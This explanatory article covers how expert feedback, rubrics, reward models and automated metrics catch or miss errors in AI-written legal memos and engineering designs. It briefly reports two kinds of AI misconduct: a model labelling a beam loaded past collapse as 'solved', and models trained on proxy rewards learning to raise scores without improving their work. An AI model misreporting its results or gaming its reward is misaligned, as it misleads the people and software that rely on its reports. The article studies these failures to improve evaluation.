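# Expert feedback on legal citations and engineering safety margins: what it catches, how to collect it and how to train on it

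## What expert feedback is and where it enters the training of a model

Expert feedback is a domain expert's recorded judgement of something a language model has produced. A domain expert is someone with the training and practice to judge the work, such as a practising lawyer or a licensed engineer. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people now use them to draft legal memos, run engineering calculations and design machine parts. Developers collect expert feedback to evaluate and improve their models. They pay for it because some of the worst errors in law and engineering look like good work to non-experts.

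Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the written examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* reports that the judgment drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was nearly indistinguishable from a professional document, and that the examining jury at first thought the generated judgments were sound. On closer reading, the jury found rulings only loosely connected to the dispute and conclusions that did not follow from them. It gave all three models 0 points out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. The test covered a single case, and newer models have since replaced all three.

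The engineering example is more recent. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, gave twelve models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, some of them loaded past the point of failure. One beam could carry 1.701 times its reference load, and the problem specified 2.211 times, about 30% more than the beam could bear. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 marked the problem "solved" and returned a figure for the bending moment left in the beam after unloading, which has no valid value for a collapsed beam. Its reply also included a statement that the load exceeded the collapse limit. A lay reader would see precise figures and a reassuring status, and software that reads only the status would pass the design on.

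### From a judgement to a training signal

Training a model on a person's opinion starts with several outputs for the same prompt. The person either picks the better of two or marks each one against stated criteria. A pick is recorded as a preference label, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as a variable that equals 1 if the evaluator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The label doesn't record how much better the preferred response was, or why.

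Training needs scores for far more outputs than people can read. One way to produce them automatically is to train a second model, called a reward model, on the human judgements. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. They then adjust the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices. Under this formula, two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an output that scores two points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred.

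The other way is to use a rubric, a list of stated criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a program uses to mark the output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and describes how rubrics went from a tool for grading models to a signal for training them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reward as Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is 1 if the output meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. In one version of the method, an essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3.

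Suppose a rubric for a legal memo has three criteria: the cited case supports the claim (essential, weight 1.0), the memo answers the opposing argument (important, 0.7), and it fits on two pages (optional, 0.3). A memo that misuses its case but meets the other two criteria scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.5. A memo that meets only the citation criterion also scores 0.5. A supervising lawyer would not consider them equal, because misusing the case is a disqualifying error, one that fails the whole output whatever its score on other criteria. A weighted average doesn't account for such errors unless the rubric's author provides for them.

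Training then teaches the model to produce higher-scoring outputs. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation, the model writes a group of outputs for one prompt, the reward model or rubric scores them, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Outputs above the average become more likely and those below it less likely. If every output in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate that with pass-or-fail scoring, a model that succeeds one time in ten will produce uniform scores in 43% of groups of eight. Graded scores can still separate a near miss from a hopeless attempt when both would fail.

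Their own project, at the investment firm Vanguard, took expert feedback all the way into training. The task was to rewrite a user's question so that a search engine found the right documents. Experts graded roughly 100 rewrites as 0, 1 or 2 and explained each grade. The team condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a language model used to score new rewrites. Before training began, the team checked the model's scores against held-back expert labels. Search results improved by up to 6% over training on pass-or-fail rewards. However, the training questions came from a public general-knowledge set, and the reward combined the criteria-based score with an automatic search score. The project is therefore stronger evidence that about a hundred expert judgements can be used in training than that they can teach a model professional skills.

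Any such reward only approximates the expert's judgement, and a model trained hard enough on it will learn to raise the score without improving the work. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, therefore stop training when this happens, collect fresh expert judgements, rebuild the reward and resume.

Developers also use the same kinds of judgement for evaluation, which measures a model without changing it. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that pairwise choices and rubric scores dominate in both uses. Errors that judges miss do more harm in training, though. If evaluators overlook misused legal cases, the developer overrates the model, but if the people who label training data overlook them, the model is rewarded for producing more. Once a model has been trained on a set of judgements, a good result on that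 set is no longer independent evidence of the model's quality.

*CADBench* (2026), a test of AI-generated part designs, warns that a good benchmark score does not certify a design for manufacture, and recommends that qualified engineers review each design before anyone builds it. This professional review protects one project, but it becomes expert feedback only if somebody records the verdict and the developer uses it.

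### The cheaper signals

*JudgmentBench* reports about 3,000 judgements by attorneys on 30 legal tasks and values the attorneys' time at roughly $48,500. Because of costs like this, most developers try something cheaper first.

The cheapest feedback is an automated metric, a score that a program computes without human judgement. For text, it may be word overlap with a reference answer. For a three-dimensional part, it is often intersection over union (IoU), which *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) defines as the volume that the generated and correct shapes share, divided by the volume they cover together. Both metrics measure resemblance, so a small error barely changes the score. Changing all four words of a case name in a thousand-word memo leaves 99.6% of the words matching, and *DrawScore* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a misplaced hole barely lowers IoU.

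Generic preference labels come from people without training in the subject. They measure which output an ordinary reader prefers, which is useful when the product is for ordinary readers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied a similar measure, overall quality scores from 1 to 5. One group of crowdworkers scored the outputs and another marked specific faults. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The researchers then had models write in assertive or cautious tones and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and they missed more of them when the text was assertive. The models date from 2023 and the tasks were everyday ones such as news summaries, but the weakness was in the readers, and there is little reason to think readers have become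 better at catching these errors.

A model grader is a language model that marks another model's output. Its marks measure how good the output looks to a system that has read widely but may not check anything. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked three models to choose between a right and a wrong answer to factual questions. When the wrong answer merely sounded certain and the right one hesitant, the graders chose correctly 92 to 99% of the time. When the wrong answer carried invented citations and scholarly jargon, the figures fell to 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 51% for Google's Gemma 4 26B, which is about chance. A confident tone therefore rarely misled these graders, but invented citations and jargon misled them much more often, and legal errors often take the form of false citations. A warning in the instructions raised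 Claude's figure to 91% and Gemma's to 75%.

The evidence on this is mixed. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that padding answers with references lowered their scores, but those references were real or at least relevant, and none had been attached to a false claim. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 medical studies, reports moderate to strong alignment between model graders and experts in many settings, with wide variation by task, rubric and model. Agreement was poor in the Polish examination. Even with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, GPT-4o gave every candidate 28 out of 30 for legal provisions. Its total scores ranged from 85 to 90 out of 100, while the jury's ranged from 8 to 37.

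The same error can pass all these signals because they measure resemblance, appeal or plausibility, which can be judged from the output alone or by comparing it with a reference. Whether a case supports a claim depends on what the court wrote, and whether a beam holds depends on the steel. To catch a bad citation, a reviewer has to open the case and know enough law to see that the passage decides a different point. Being qualified is not enough, since the Polish jurors were specialists and also believed the drafts until they read them closely.

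### What a citation claims, and what a safety margin is for

A lawyer who ends a sentence with the name of a case and a paragraph number claims that the case exists, that the court decided the point in question, that this decision appears at the exact page or paragraph cited (the pincite), and that no later decision has overturned it. The court's decision on the point is called the holding, and it carries more weight than a remark made in passing. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the decisions of higher courts bind lower ones, so earlier cases are part of the law. A judge cannot search all of the law for every dispute and depends on lawyers to point to the right parts truthfully, which is why courts have sanctioned lawyers who cited cases that do not exist. In a system built mainly on statutes, like Poland's, lawyers more often cite a numbered provision, but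 the reader still needs the reference to check the step from the law to the conclusion.

A tolerance is the permitted deviation of a dimension from its stated value. A hole specified as 10 mm ± 0.1 mm is acceptable anywhere from 9.9 to 10.1 mm. No machine cuts every hole to exactly the same size, so the tolerance sets how much the holes can vary before a bolt no longer fits. Researchers who study generated designs also use the word for something different, a setting in the scoring software. In the DrawScore metric of Chen and colleagues, it is 0.5% of the part's diagonal. That is 2 mm on a part with a 400 mm diagonal, and a bolt hole 2 mm out of place can be useless.

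The factor of safety is the load or stress a part can bear divided by the load or stress it is expected to bear. A bracket that fails at 30 kilonewtons and should never carry more than 10 has a factor of 3. The extra capacity allows for things the designer cannot know exactly, such as a weak batch of steel, a careless weld or a heavier load than planned. A factor of 1 leaves no extra capacity. For the beam that Opus 5 marked "solved", the factor against collapse was 1.701 / 2.211, or about 0.77.

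### Three kinds of question

Not every question about a memo or a design needs an expert, and not every question that needs one has a single answer.

| | Law | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| A program can settle it | Does the cited case exist? Do the quoted words appear on the cited page? | Is the hole within its tolerance? Does the stated load exceed the computed collapse load? |
| It has one answer, which takes expert knowledge to find | Does the holding support the claim? | Which strength value governs where two beam sections meet? |
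| Competent experts may differ | Which of two sound briefs is more persuasive? | Is a factor of safety above the required minimum worth the extra weight? |

The collapsing beam belongs in the top row. Yang and Wang computed every limit with two independent solvers, and either would have caught the error, so it is wasteful to have an engineer look for such errors. Models vary widely on the same task. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs without a false alarm, while Opus 5 rejected 1 of the 20 impossible beams in the main set, although it calculated the limits almost perfectly when asked only for those.

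But a solver's answer depends on how someone sets up the problem. At one support of these beams a stronger and a weaker section meet, and both solvers used the weaker section's strength, as standard theory requires. With the stronger value, 14 of the 20 impossible beams become feasible. This ambiguity does not explain Opus 5's errors, since it still accepted 16 of the 20 when the problem stated the rule. Choosing the value belongs in the middle row because it has a right answer that the program cannot supply. The Polish jury was answering the same kind of question when it found that one model had confused a ban on supplementing documents with the question of whether a bid met the requirements.

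In the bottom row, even the real-world outcome is a poor guide. Yang and colleagues point out that a strong brief can lose on bad facts, and a weak one can win because the law favours its side. Agreement among experts depends heavily on what they are judging. For *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts per question scored 50 mediation cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.61 on the risk of litigation but only 0.34 on how satisfied the parties would be. Medicine has the same difficulty. In the studies of complex reasoning covered by *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), physicians agreed with each other hardly more than model graders agreed with physicians. Low agreement does not prove that a question belongs in this row, since vague wording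 also produces it.

A developer who sorts the questions can send the top row to software and keep the experts for the other two rows. If two lawyers disagree about a holding, one of them has probably misread it, and it is worth finding out which. But both may be right when they disagree about which brief is more persuasive, and forcing a single label would train the model on one lawyer's taste.

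## Checking legal citations: what software can settle and what needs a lawyer

Any of the claims in a legal citation can be wrong. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, 505 U.S. 833, 877 (1992), the names identify the parties, 505 is the volume of the US Supreme Court's official reports, 833 is the page where the decision begins, 877 is the pincite and 1992 is the year. The writer also implies that the decision carries weight with the court reading the document.

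A reviewer can save work by checking these claims in a fixed order, easiest first. If a cited case doesn't exist, for example, the reviewer doesn't need to look for the quotation.

| Check | What answers it | Where reading and judgement begin |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A search in a case-law database | When the search finds nothing, which may be a gap in the database |
| The name and reference match | The same search | When a case goes by several names or produced several opinions |
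| The pincite is right | A copy of the opinion with the official page numbers | When the writer paraphrases instead of quoting |
| The quotation is exact | A text search of the opinion | When an omission changes the meaning |
| The passage supports the claim | A lawyer who reads the opinion; a model can flag suspects | Immediately |
| The case is still good law on that point | A citator, which lists later decisions and labels how they treated the case | When a later decision criticises or overrules part of the case |
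| The case binds or persuades this court | The ranking of courts | When it is unclear which law governs, or how much weight an opinion carries |

### One citation through every check

Suppose a memo written today says that an abortion restriction is invalid if it places an undue burden on the woman, and cites page 877 of *Casey*. The memo also quotes the opinion's definition of an undue burden, "placing a substantial obstacle in the path of a woman seeking an abortion".

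Software can check whether a cited case exists by searching for its citation. A search for 505 U.S. 833, for example, finds the case in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and in Westlaw and Lexis, the subscription services that most American lawyers use. Invented cases fail this check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, collected real errors from court filings. In one, a self-represented Nevada litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no real case. But a failed search is only a reason to look further, because CourtListener had no record of 2,854 of the 27,949 citations the researchers extracted from genuine briefs, about one in ten.

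The name matches the reference too, as long as the program accepts short forms. A strict comparison with the full name, *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pennsylvania v. Casey*, would reject the version that lawyers normally use. *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* contains a real mismatch, where a lawyer gave a Pennsylvania decision a Westlaw number that belongs to an unrelated New York decision.

Page 877 does define an undue burden. Anyone can confirm this for free because the Supreme Court posts page-numbered volumes online, but the official page numbers for many lower-court decisions are available only by subscription. A text search also finds the quoted words on that page. If the memo had said "significant obstacle" instead, the search would have failed, though few readers would have noticed the difference. The quotation is exact but stops before the words "of a nonviable fetus". A text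 search cannot show whether that omission matters. It matters here because the memo's sentence covers all abortion restrictions, while the test on page 877 applied only before viability.

A lawyer checking whether the passage supports the claim would correct that sentence and then look up which justices joined the passage. Three justices, O'Connor, Kennedy and Souter, wrote *Casey*'s joint opinion. Two more joined parts of it, which made those parts the opinion of the Court, but they did not join the part containing page 877. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), when no reasoning has a majority of the nine justices, lower courts follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result. They therefore applied the undue burden test, and in 2016 a majority of the Supreme Court applied it in *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt*. The test was binding for decades, but a memo that attributed page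 877 to "the Court" would have been imprecise, and careful writers added "plurality opinion" after the citation.

The citation fails the next check because the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). Under the federal Constitution, courts now uphold an abortion restriction if the legislature could reasonably have thought that it served a legitimate interest. A citator shows the overruling prominently, but nothing on page 877 does. The error is disqualifying because the memo applies the wrong test, and any advice based on it is likely to be wrong.

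The memo can't rely on *Casey* for a federal constitutional right to abortion in any American court, because *Dobbs* overruled it and Supreme Court decisions on the federal Constitution bind them all. A state court interpreting its own constitution may still find *Casey*'s reasoning persuasive, provided the brief says that *Dobbs* overruled it. The citation would also be correct in a history of abortion law. A reviewer therefore needs to see the sentence containing the citation and know which court it is meant for to judge whether the citation is wrong.

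A decision overruled only in part is harder to check. *Monroe v. Pape* (1961) concerned a federal statute that lets people sue over violations of their constitutional rights. The Supreme Court held that police officers could be liable under the statute even if their conduct also broke state law, and that cities could not be sued under it. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Court overruled the holding on cities but kept the one on officers. A citator warns about *Monroe* whichever holding a memo cites, so a program that rejected every case with a warning would reject a memo that correctly cites *Monroe* on police officers. According to Vanderbilt University's law library guide, when a citator shows a warning, the later court may have been dealing with a different issue, and the only way to find out is to read its decision.

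An error is harder to catch when the cited case still stands but the rule it is cited for has been overturned. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 test of commercial research tools in which Lexis+ AI gave the undue burden test as current law. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned, but relied on a passage describing *Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A citator check on *Reynolds* alone would have missed the error, so the reviewer also has to find where the cited case got its rule and check that source.

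### How much a model catches

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure how much of this checking a language model can do. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs filed in US federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. Each altered citation got one error: an impossible volume or page, another case's name, a wrong pincite, a quotation with one or two words swapped for synonyms, or a misstated holding. Another 300 entries are language models' statements of what a case held, which the researchers checked by hand against Westlaw. Of the benchmark's 4,499 citations, 1,107 contain an error.

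They tested five models on 390 of the entries. OpenAI's GPT-5 (released in August 2025) did best, working as an agent that could look up citations in CourtListener, search the web, and open and search opinions. It had up to 30 steps per excerpt and kept a running record of what it had judged correct, wrong or undecided. It found 82.8% of the errors with these tools and 63.1% without them. The table compares it with a much smaller model that had the same tools.

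| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 96.8% |
| Name and reference don't match | 97.1% | 94.1% |
| Wrong pincite | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| Altered quotation | 82.6% | 32.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% | 49.6% |

The smaller model does almost as well as the larger one when a database search is enough, but much worse when the agent has to read. GPT-5 spent nearly half its steps searching inside opinions it had already found, more than any other model in the test.

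Both failed on pincites because CourtListener doesn't carry the official page numbers. A better model would not fix this, though a subscription to a database that has them might. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a research summary by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, compares the United States with Canada, where a free database called CanLII covers most court decisions. But CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to use it.

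Altered quotations were hard for a different reason. The synonyms preserve the meaning, so the sentence sounds right and the agent has to compare its words with the opinion. The agent often ran out of steps before it could do this, or repeated searches that had already failed. It hit the step limit on 36.7% of the test excerpts. When the researchers examined the fake cases, mismatched names and altered quotations it had missed, they traced a quarter of the misses to that limit. A simple text search compares quotations reliably once it has the opinion's text, so a developer would do better to write an ordinary program for them and use the model for something else.

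To catch misrepresented content, the agent must find the right passage and understand it. The 84% probably overstates how well GPT-5 does this in real briefs. Of the 300 model-written holdings, the researchers confirmed only 42 as correct. The other 258 make up most of the benchmark's 416 misrepresentations, so a system that flagged every bare statement of a holding would score well without reading the cited opinions. A lawyer's misuse of a case is usually less obvious. In *Jakes v. Youngblood*, for example, a motion cited a real Pennsylvania defamation case for a requirement that the opinion never discusses.

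GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 47.6% of the passages it flagged contained a listed error. At these rates, a set with 100 real errors would produce about 174 flags, 83 right and 91 wrong, and 17 errors would go unflagged. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags in ordinary briefs, because the researchers planted errors far more densely than they normally occur. Some false alarms occurred because the models treated a missing record as proof that a citation was invented. Of 129 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 24% and Qwen3.5-27B flagged 66%.

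The agent's unexpected flags included more than ten real mistakes by the original lawyers, such as "216 F.3d 659" for "276 F.3d 659". The researchers added these to their list of errors. Professional work used as an answer key is likely to contain a few such mistakes.

Newer models may well read opinions better than GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. But LePhantomCite has no category for overruled cases, and CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. A system could therefore score 100% on the benchmark and still approve the memo that cites *Casey*.

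### Commercial research tools in 2024

Legal publishers tried to prevent false citations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database of real legal documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested claims like this between March and May 2024 by putting just over 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without a database. They had registered the questions publicly in advance so that they couldn't choose questions to suit the results.

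The researchers scored each answer for correctness, meaning that its statements were true and relevant, and each correct answer for groundedness, meaning that its key statements cited legal sources that support them. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*. It is correct but ungrounded if it has no citation, which the researchers called incomplete, and correct but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

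By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on more than one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error. Lexis+ AI gave a correct and grounded answer 65% of the time, Westlaw's tool about 42% and Ask Practical Law AI about 19%. Ask Practical Law AI left 62% of its answers incomplete, largely because it could search only articles written by the publisher's own lawyers.

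The researchers used their own legal expertise to mark the answers by hand. To test the marking scheme, a fourth marker scored 48 of the answers without seeing the first scores or speaking to the other three. The fourth marker's final labels matched the originals in 85.4% of cases, and the agreement score after correction for chance was 0.77. That is high for legal judgements, probably largely because of the written definitions.

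Many of the errors would pass every check up to the quotation. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's actual holding in *Robers v. United States*. It credited a court with recognising players' property rights in an online game, when the court was only describing the defendant's announcement. It also described Nebraska's supreme court as having reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a California decision, *In re Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which overturned it, in support.

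These tools have changed since, so the rates should not be taken as current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still repeats the range of 17% to 33%, and points to a 2026 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of the problem. For someone collecting expert feedback, the marking scheme remains more useful than the rates. If lawyers mark only whether a memo reaches the right conclusion, a model can get full marks for a right answer that cites a useless case. Marking the citation separately prevents this, but takes the lawyer longer.

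### Citators are expert labels too

A citator's warnings usually come from editors with legal training, who read a later decision and label how it treats an earlier one, for example as "overruled", "criticised" or "distinguished". These labels are sometimes wrong or missing.

In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared the citators Shepard's (Lexis), KeyCite (Westlaw) and BCite (Bloomberg). He examined 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one citator had recorded that the later decision treated the earlier one negatively. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite more than two thirds. All three agreed that there was negative treatment in only 53 of the pairs (beSpacific, *Is it a “Good” Case?*). Hellyer concluded that the results "depend mainly on which citator you happen to be using" (quoted in Niedringhaus, 2019, *Is it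 a “Good” Case?*).

The true error rate may have been higher, because Hellyer drew his sample from treatments that at least one service had caught, which leaves out any that all three missed. But many of the disagreements were probably about mild criticism, and a citator is much less likely to miss a famous overruling like *Dobbs*. The services may also have improved in the eight years since the study.

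A clean citator report is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a case is still law. Citators miss different things, so running two catches more than running one. A developer who uses citator labels as the answer key for training should have lawyers read a sample of the later decisions, including some that the citator did not flag. Otherwise, training will penalize a model for correctly spotting an overruling that the citator missed.

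### Scores that compare wording

ROUGE is the usual metric for word overlap with an expert's text. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers, then matches each word with the most similar one in the other text, so synonyms count.

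Suppose the expert wrote "the court held that the deadline is not jurisdictional", meaning that a court can still hear a case filed late. A model writes "the court held that the deadline is jurisdictional". This reverses the holding, but it gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.94 out of 1 because it uses eight of the expert's nine words. Another model writes "missing the deadline does not strip the court of power to hear the case". This is correct but scores 0.43.

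The best-known evidence on how these metrics compare with lawyers' opinions comes from *Legal Case Document Summarization* (Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022). Legal experts gave summaries of court decisions an overall score, and the researchers correlated each metric with those scores. The correlations were 0.21 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, 0.13 for ROUGE-L and 0.07 for BERTScore, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

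Later papers repeat these numbers without mentioning how little data they are based on. For each of seven summarising programs, the researchers correlated five expert scores with five metric scores, then averaged the seven results. By a rough calculation, the margin of error is about 0.5 either way, even if the seven results are independent. The study therefore gives no reason to trust the metrics, but it cannot show that they are as bad as a correlation of 0.07 suggests. It also tested summaries, which may contain no citations.

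*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of ways to grade legal writing, reports an experiment on case-law analysis in which the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations. *Gaps or Hallucinations?* (Hou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of task and explains one reason for the mismatch. Where a judge listed three cases in a row for one point, a model discussed each in turn. The model's wording differed a lot from the judge's, but a lawyer could accept either version.

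An automatic entailment check comes closer to testing whether a cited passage supports the memo's claim. A program compares the passage with the claim and estimates the probability that the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The memo's score might be the share of its claims that the cited passages imply. This catches the reversed holding about the deadline, and a correct paraphrase no longer loses marks for its wording.

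The weakness of an entailment check is that it tests the claim only against the cited passage, which may not state the law. Magesh and colleagues got an answer from Lexis+ AI that cited *Byrd v. State* for the claim that a Missouri statute made unauthorised camping on state land a crime. The opinion does describe the statute, so a check on that passage would pass the claim, but the court went on to strike the statute down. A check can also pass a wrong claim when the passage sets out the losing side's argument. The memo's statement of the undue burden test is outdated, yet it would get a nearly perfect entailment score because page 877 of *Casey* so clearly implies it.

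Giving the program the whole opinion helps with *Byrd*, but not with *Casey*, where the reason for the failure is in another case. Hou and colleagues tried a more flexible method, asking language models to classify the faults in a generated analysis, including claims that contradict the cited case. They worked with legal experts to label 40 paragraphs, used 20 as examples for the models and tested on the other 20. The best detector scored 67% on a measure that combines the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that were real. The test was tiny and dates from 2024, and current models should do better.

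### What courts catch

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions dealing with AI-generated falsehoods in filings, most of them fake citations. It listed 149 cases in early June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2025) and 719 in January 2026 (Social Science Space, *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents*, 2026). On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill AI (2026). Some of this almost fifteenfold increase in 16 months must come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder, and from people sending Charlotin cases they have found.

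Newer models still produce fake and mismatched citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the citations from early versions were fake or mismatched. The rate fell to 1.23% with a version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer versions also cited more cases per document, including less famous ones, which take longer to check. The researchers tested the free versions because people without lawyers are likely to use them. Paid models with access to a legal database may do much better.

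In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, the judge called such citations an abuse of the adversary system. Courts have since fined lawyers and dismissed cases. In 2025, an Indiana federal court complained that lesser sanctions were not deterring anyone, and at the start of 2026, Social Science Space described the penalties as relatively moderate. UNC Law Library reports that one state's court rules now require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

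Court records are useful to developers because the errors are real and a judge has examined them. In the *Flycatcher* litigation, 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist, which a clerk with a database could have discovered in an hour or so. An Illinois court order lists 14 citations that did not support the propositions they were cited for. Finding those errors required someone to read the opinions and compare them with the brief.

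That difference in effort affects which errors reach the records. Charlotin's database covers only errors that a court noticed and either linked to AI or suspected of being linked to it. A judge can easily notice a nonexistent case and will struggle to explain it any other way, but may miss a real case stretched beyond its holding or take it for ordinary bad lawyering. If a developer builds a test set in proportion to the court records, it will consist mostly of fake cases, which GPT-5 already caught every time in LePhantomCite. A better set would include a larger share of misused and overruled cases than the records do, and lawyers would have to find or write many of them.

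## Checking engineering designs: what software can settle and what needs an engineer

Software can settle more of an engineering design than of a legal memo, because a computer can solve the equations that describe how materials bend and break. But the answers depend on assumptions that the equations don't contain, such as how heavy a load is and whether it reverses direction.

| Check | What a program can compute | What an engineer must supply |
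|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Sizes, hole positions, volume | Which dimensions matter |
| Fit and assembly | The smallest and largest gap; whether parts overlap; whether a screwdriver reaches the screw | The tolerances the workshop can hold, and how to combine them |
| Strength and stiffness | Stress, deflection, buckling load | Materials, supports and loads |
| Code compliance | Whether a computed value is within the limit | Which building code and clauses apply |
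| The assumptions behind the other checks | What happens to the result if an assumption changes | Loads, load path, failure mode, wear and the consequences of failure |

Once someone has filled in the right-hand column, a program can do everything in the middle column. Mistakes in the right-hand column are dangerous because the program still returns precise figures.

### Geometry

Suppose a model designs a steel plate 100 mm long, 60 mm wide and 10 mm thick, with a 6 mm hole near each corner. The plate has to fit over four 5 mm bolts on a machine, but one hole is 8 mm out of place. A 5 mm bolt has only 1 mm of play in a 6 mm hole, so the plate won't fit.

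IoU, the shared volume divided by the combined volume, hardly changes. The block without holes has a volume of 60,000 mm³, and each hole removes about 282.7 mm³. The correct plate and the faulty one share the block minus five holes (the three common ones, the correct fourth and the misplaced fourth), which is 58,586 mm³. Their combined volume is the block minus the three common holes, or 59,152 mm³. The IoU is therefore 58,586 / 59,152 = 0.990.

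A plate with no holes would score 0.981. A plate with perfect holes that was 11 mm thick instead of 10 would score only 0.909, though it would probably still bolt on.

A program can catch the misplaced hole without an engineer by measuring the distances between the hole centres and comparing them with the tolerance, as long as someone has listed the distances that matter. Similarity scores are popular because they need only a reference part, but they also mark down good designs that differ from it. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that some design tasks have infinitely many valid answers, and it grades its 101 tasks with simulations and purpose-written test programs instead. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, passed 34% of them.

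Chen and colleagues worked out how quickly a local error's effect on a similarity score falls as the error gets smaller. Most of these metrics average a penalty over all the points of a shape, so an error's weight in the score is the share of points it affects multiplied by the average penalty at those points. If the error shrinks to a fraction t of its size in every direction, the share of points falls to tᵏ of its original value, where k is 3 for a volume, 2 for a surface and 1 for a line. Some metrics also make the penalty proportional to distance. A smaller error usually moves points by less, so this multiplies the weight by t again. The weight therefore shrinks as t^(k+q), where q is 1 for these metrics and 0 for those whose penalty levels off.

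| Metric | What it compares | Weight of an error at half the size |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | Volumes | 1/8 |
| Chamfer distance | Distance between surfaces | 1/8 |
| Surface F-score | Share of the surfaces that match within a tolerance | 1/4 |
| Edge Chamfer distance | Distance between sharp edges | 1/4, or 1/2 if no similar edge is nearby |
| DrawScore | Lines in three drawing views | 1/2 |

They tested this by deleting a hole from a part, using six hole radii from 1 to 16 mm. For all five metrics, the measured power was within 0.2 of the prediction.

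Their own metric, DrawScore, projects both parts into front, top and right-hand views, as in an engineering drawing, with dashed lines for hidden edges. It then measures how much of the line length in each view matches the other part and takes the lowest of the three results as the score. A small hole takes up little volume but still adds a complete circle to the drawing. By a rough calculation, the plate with the misplaced hole would score about 0.95, losing five times as many points as it does on IoU.

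The researchers scored 1,188 parts made by existing AI design agents. Of the 1,007 parts with an IoU of at least 0.95, 190 had a DrawScore below 0.95, and the lowest was 0.42. Only 10 of the 827 parts with a DrawScore of at least 0.95 had an IoU below 0.95, because agents usually get the bulk of a part right before the details.

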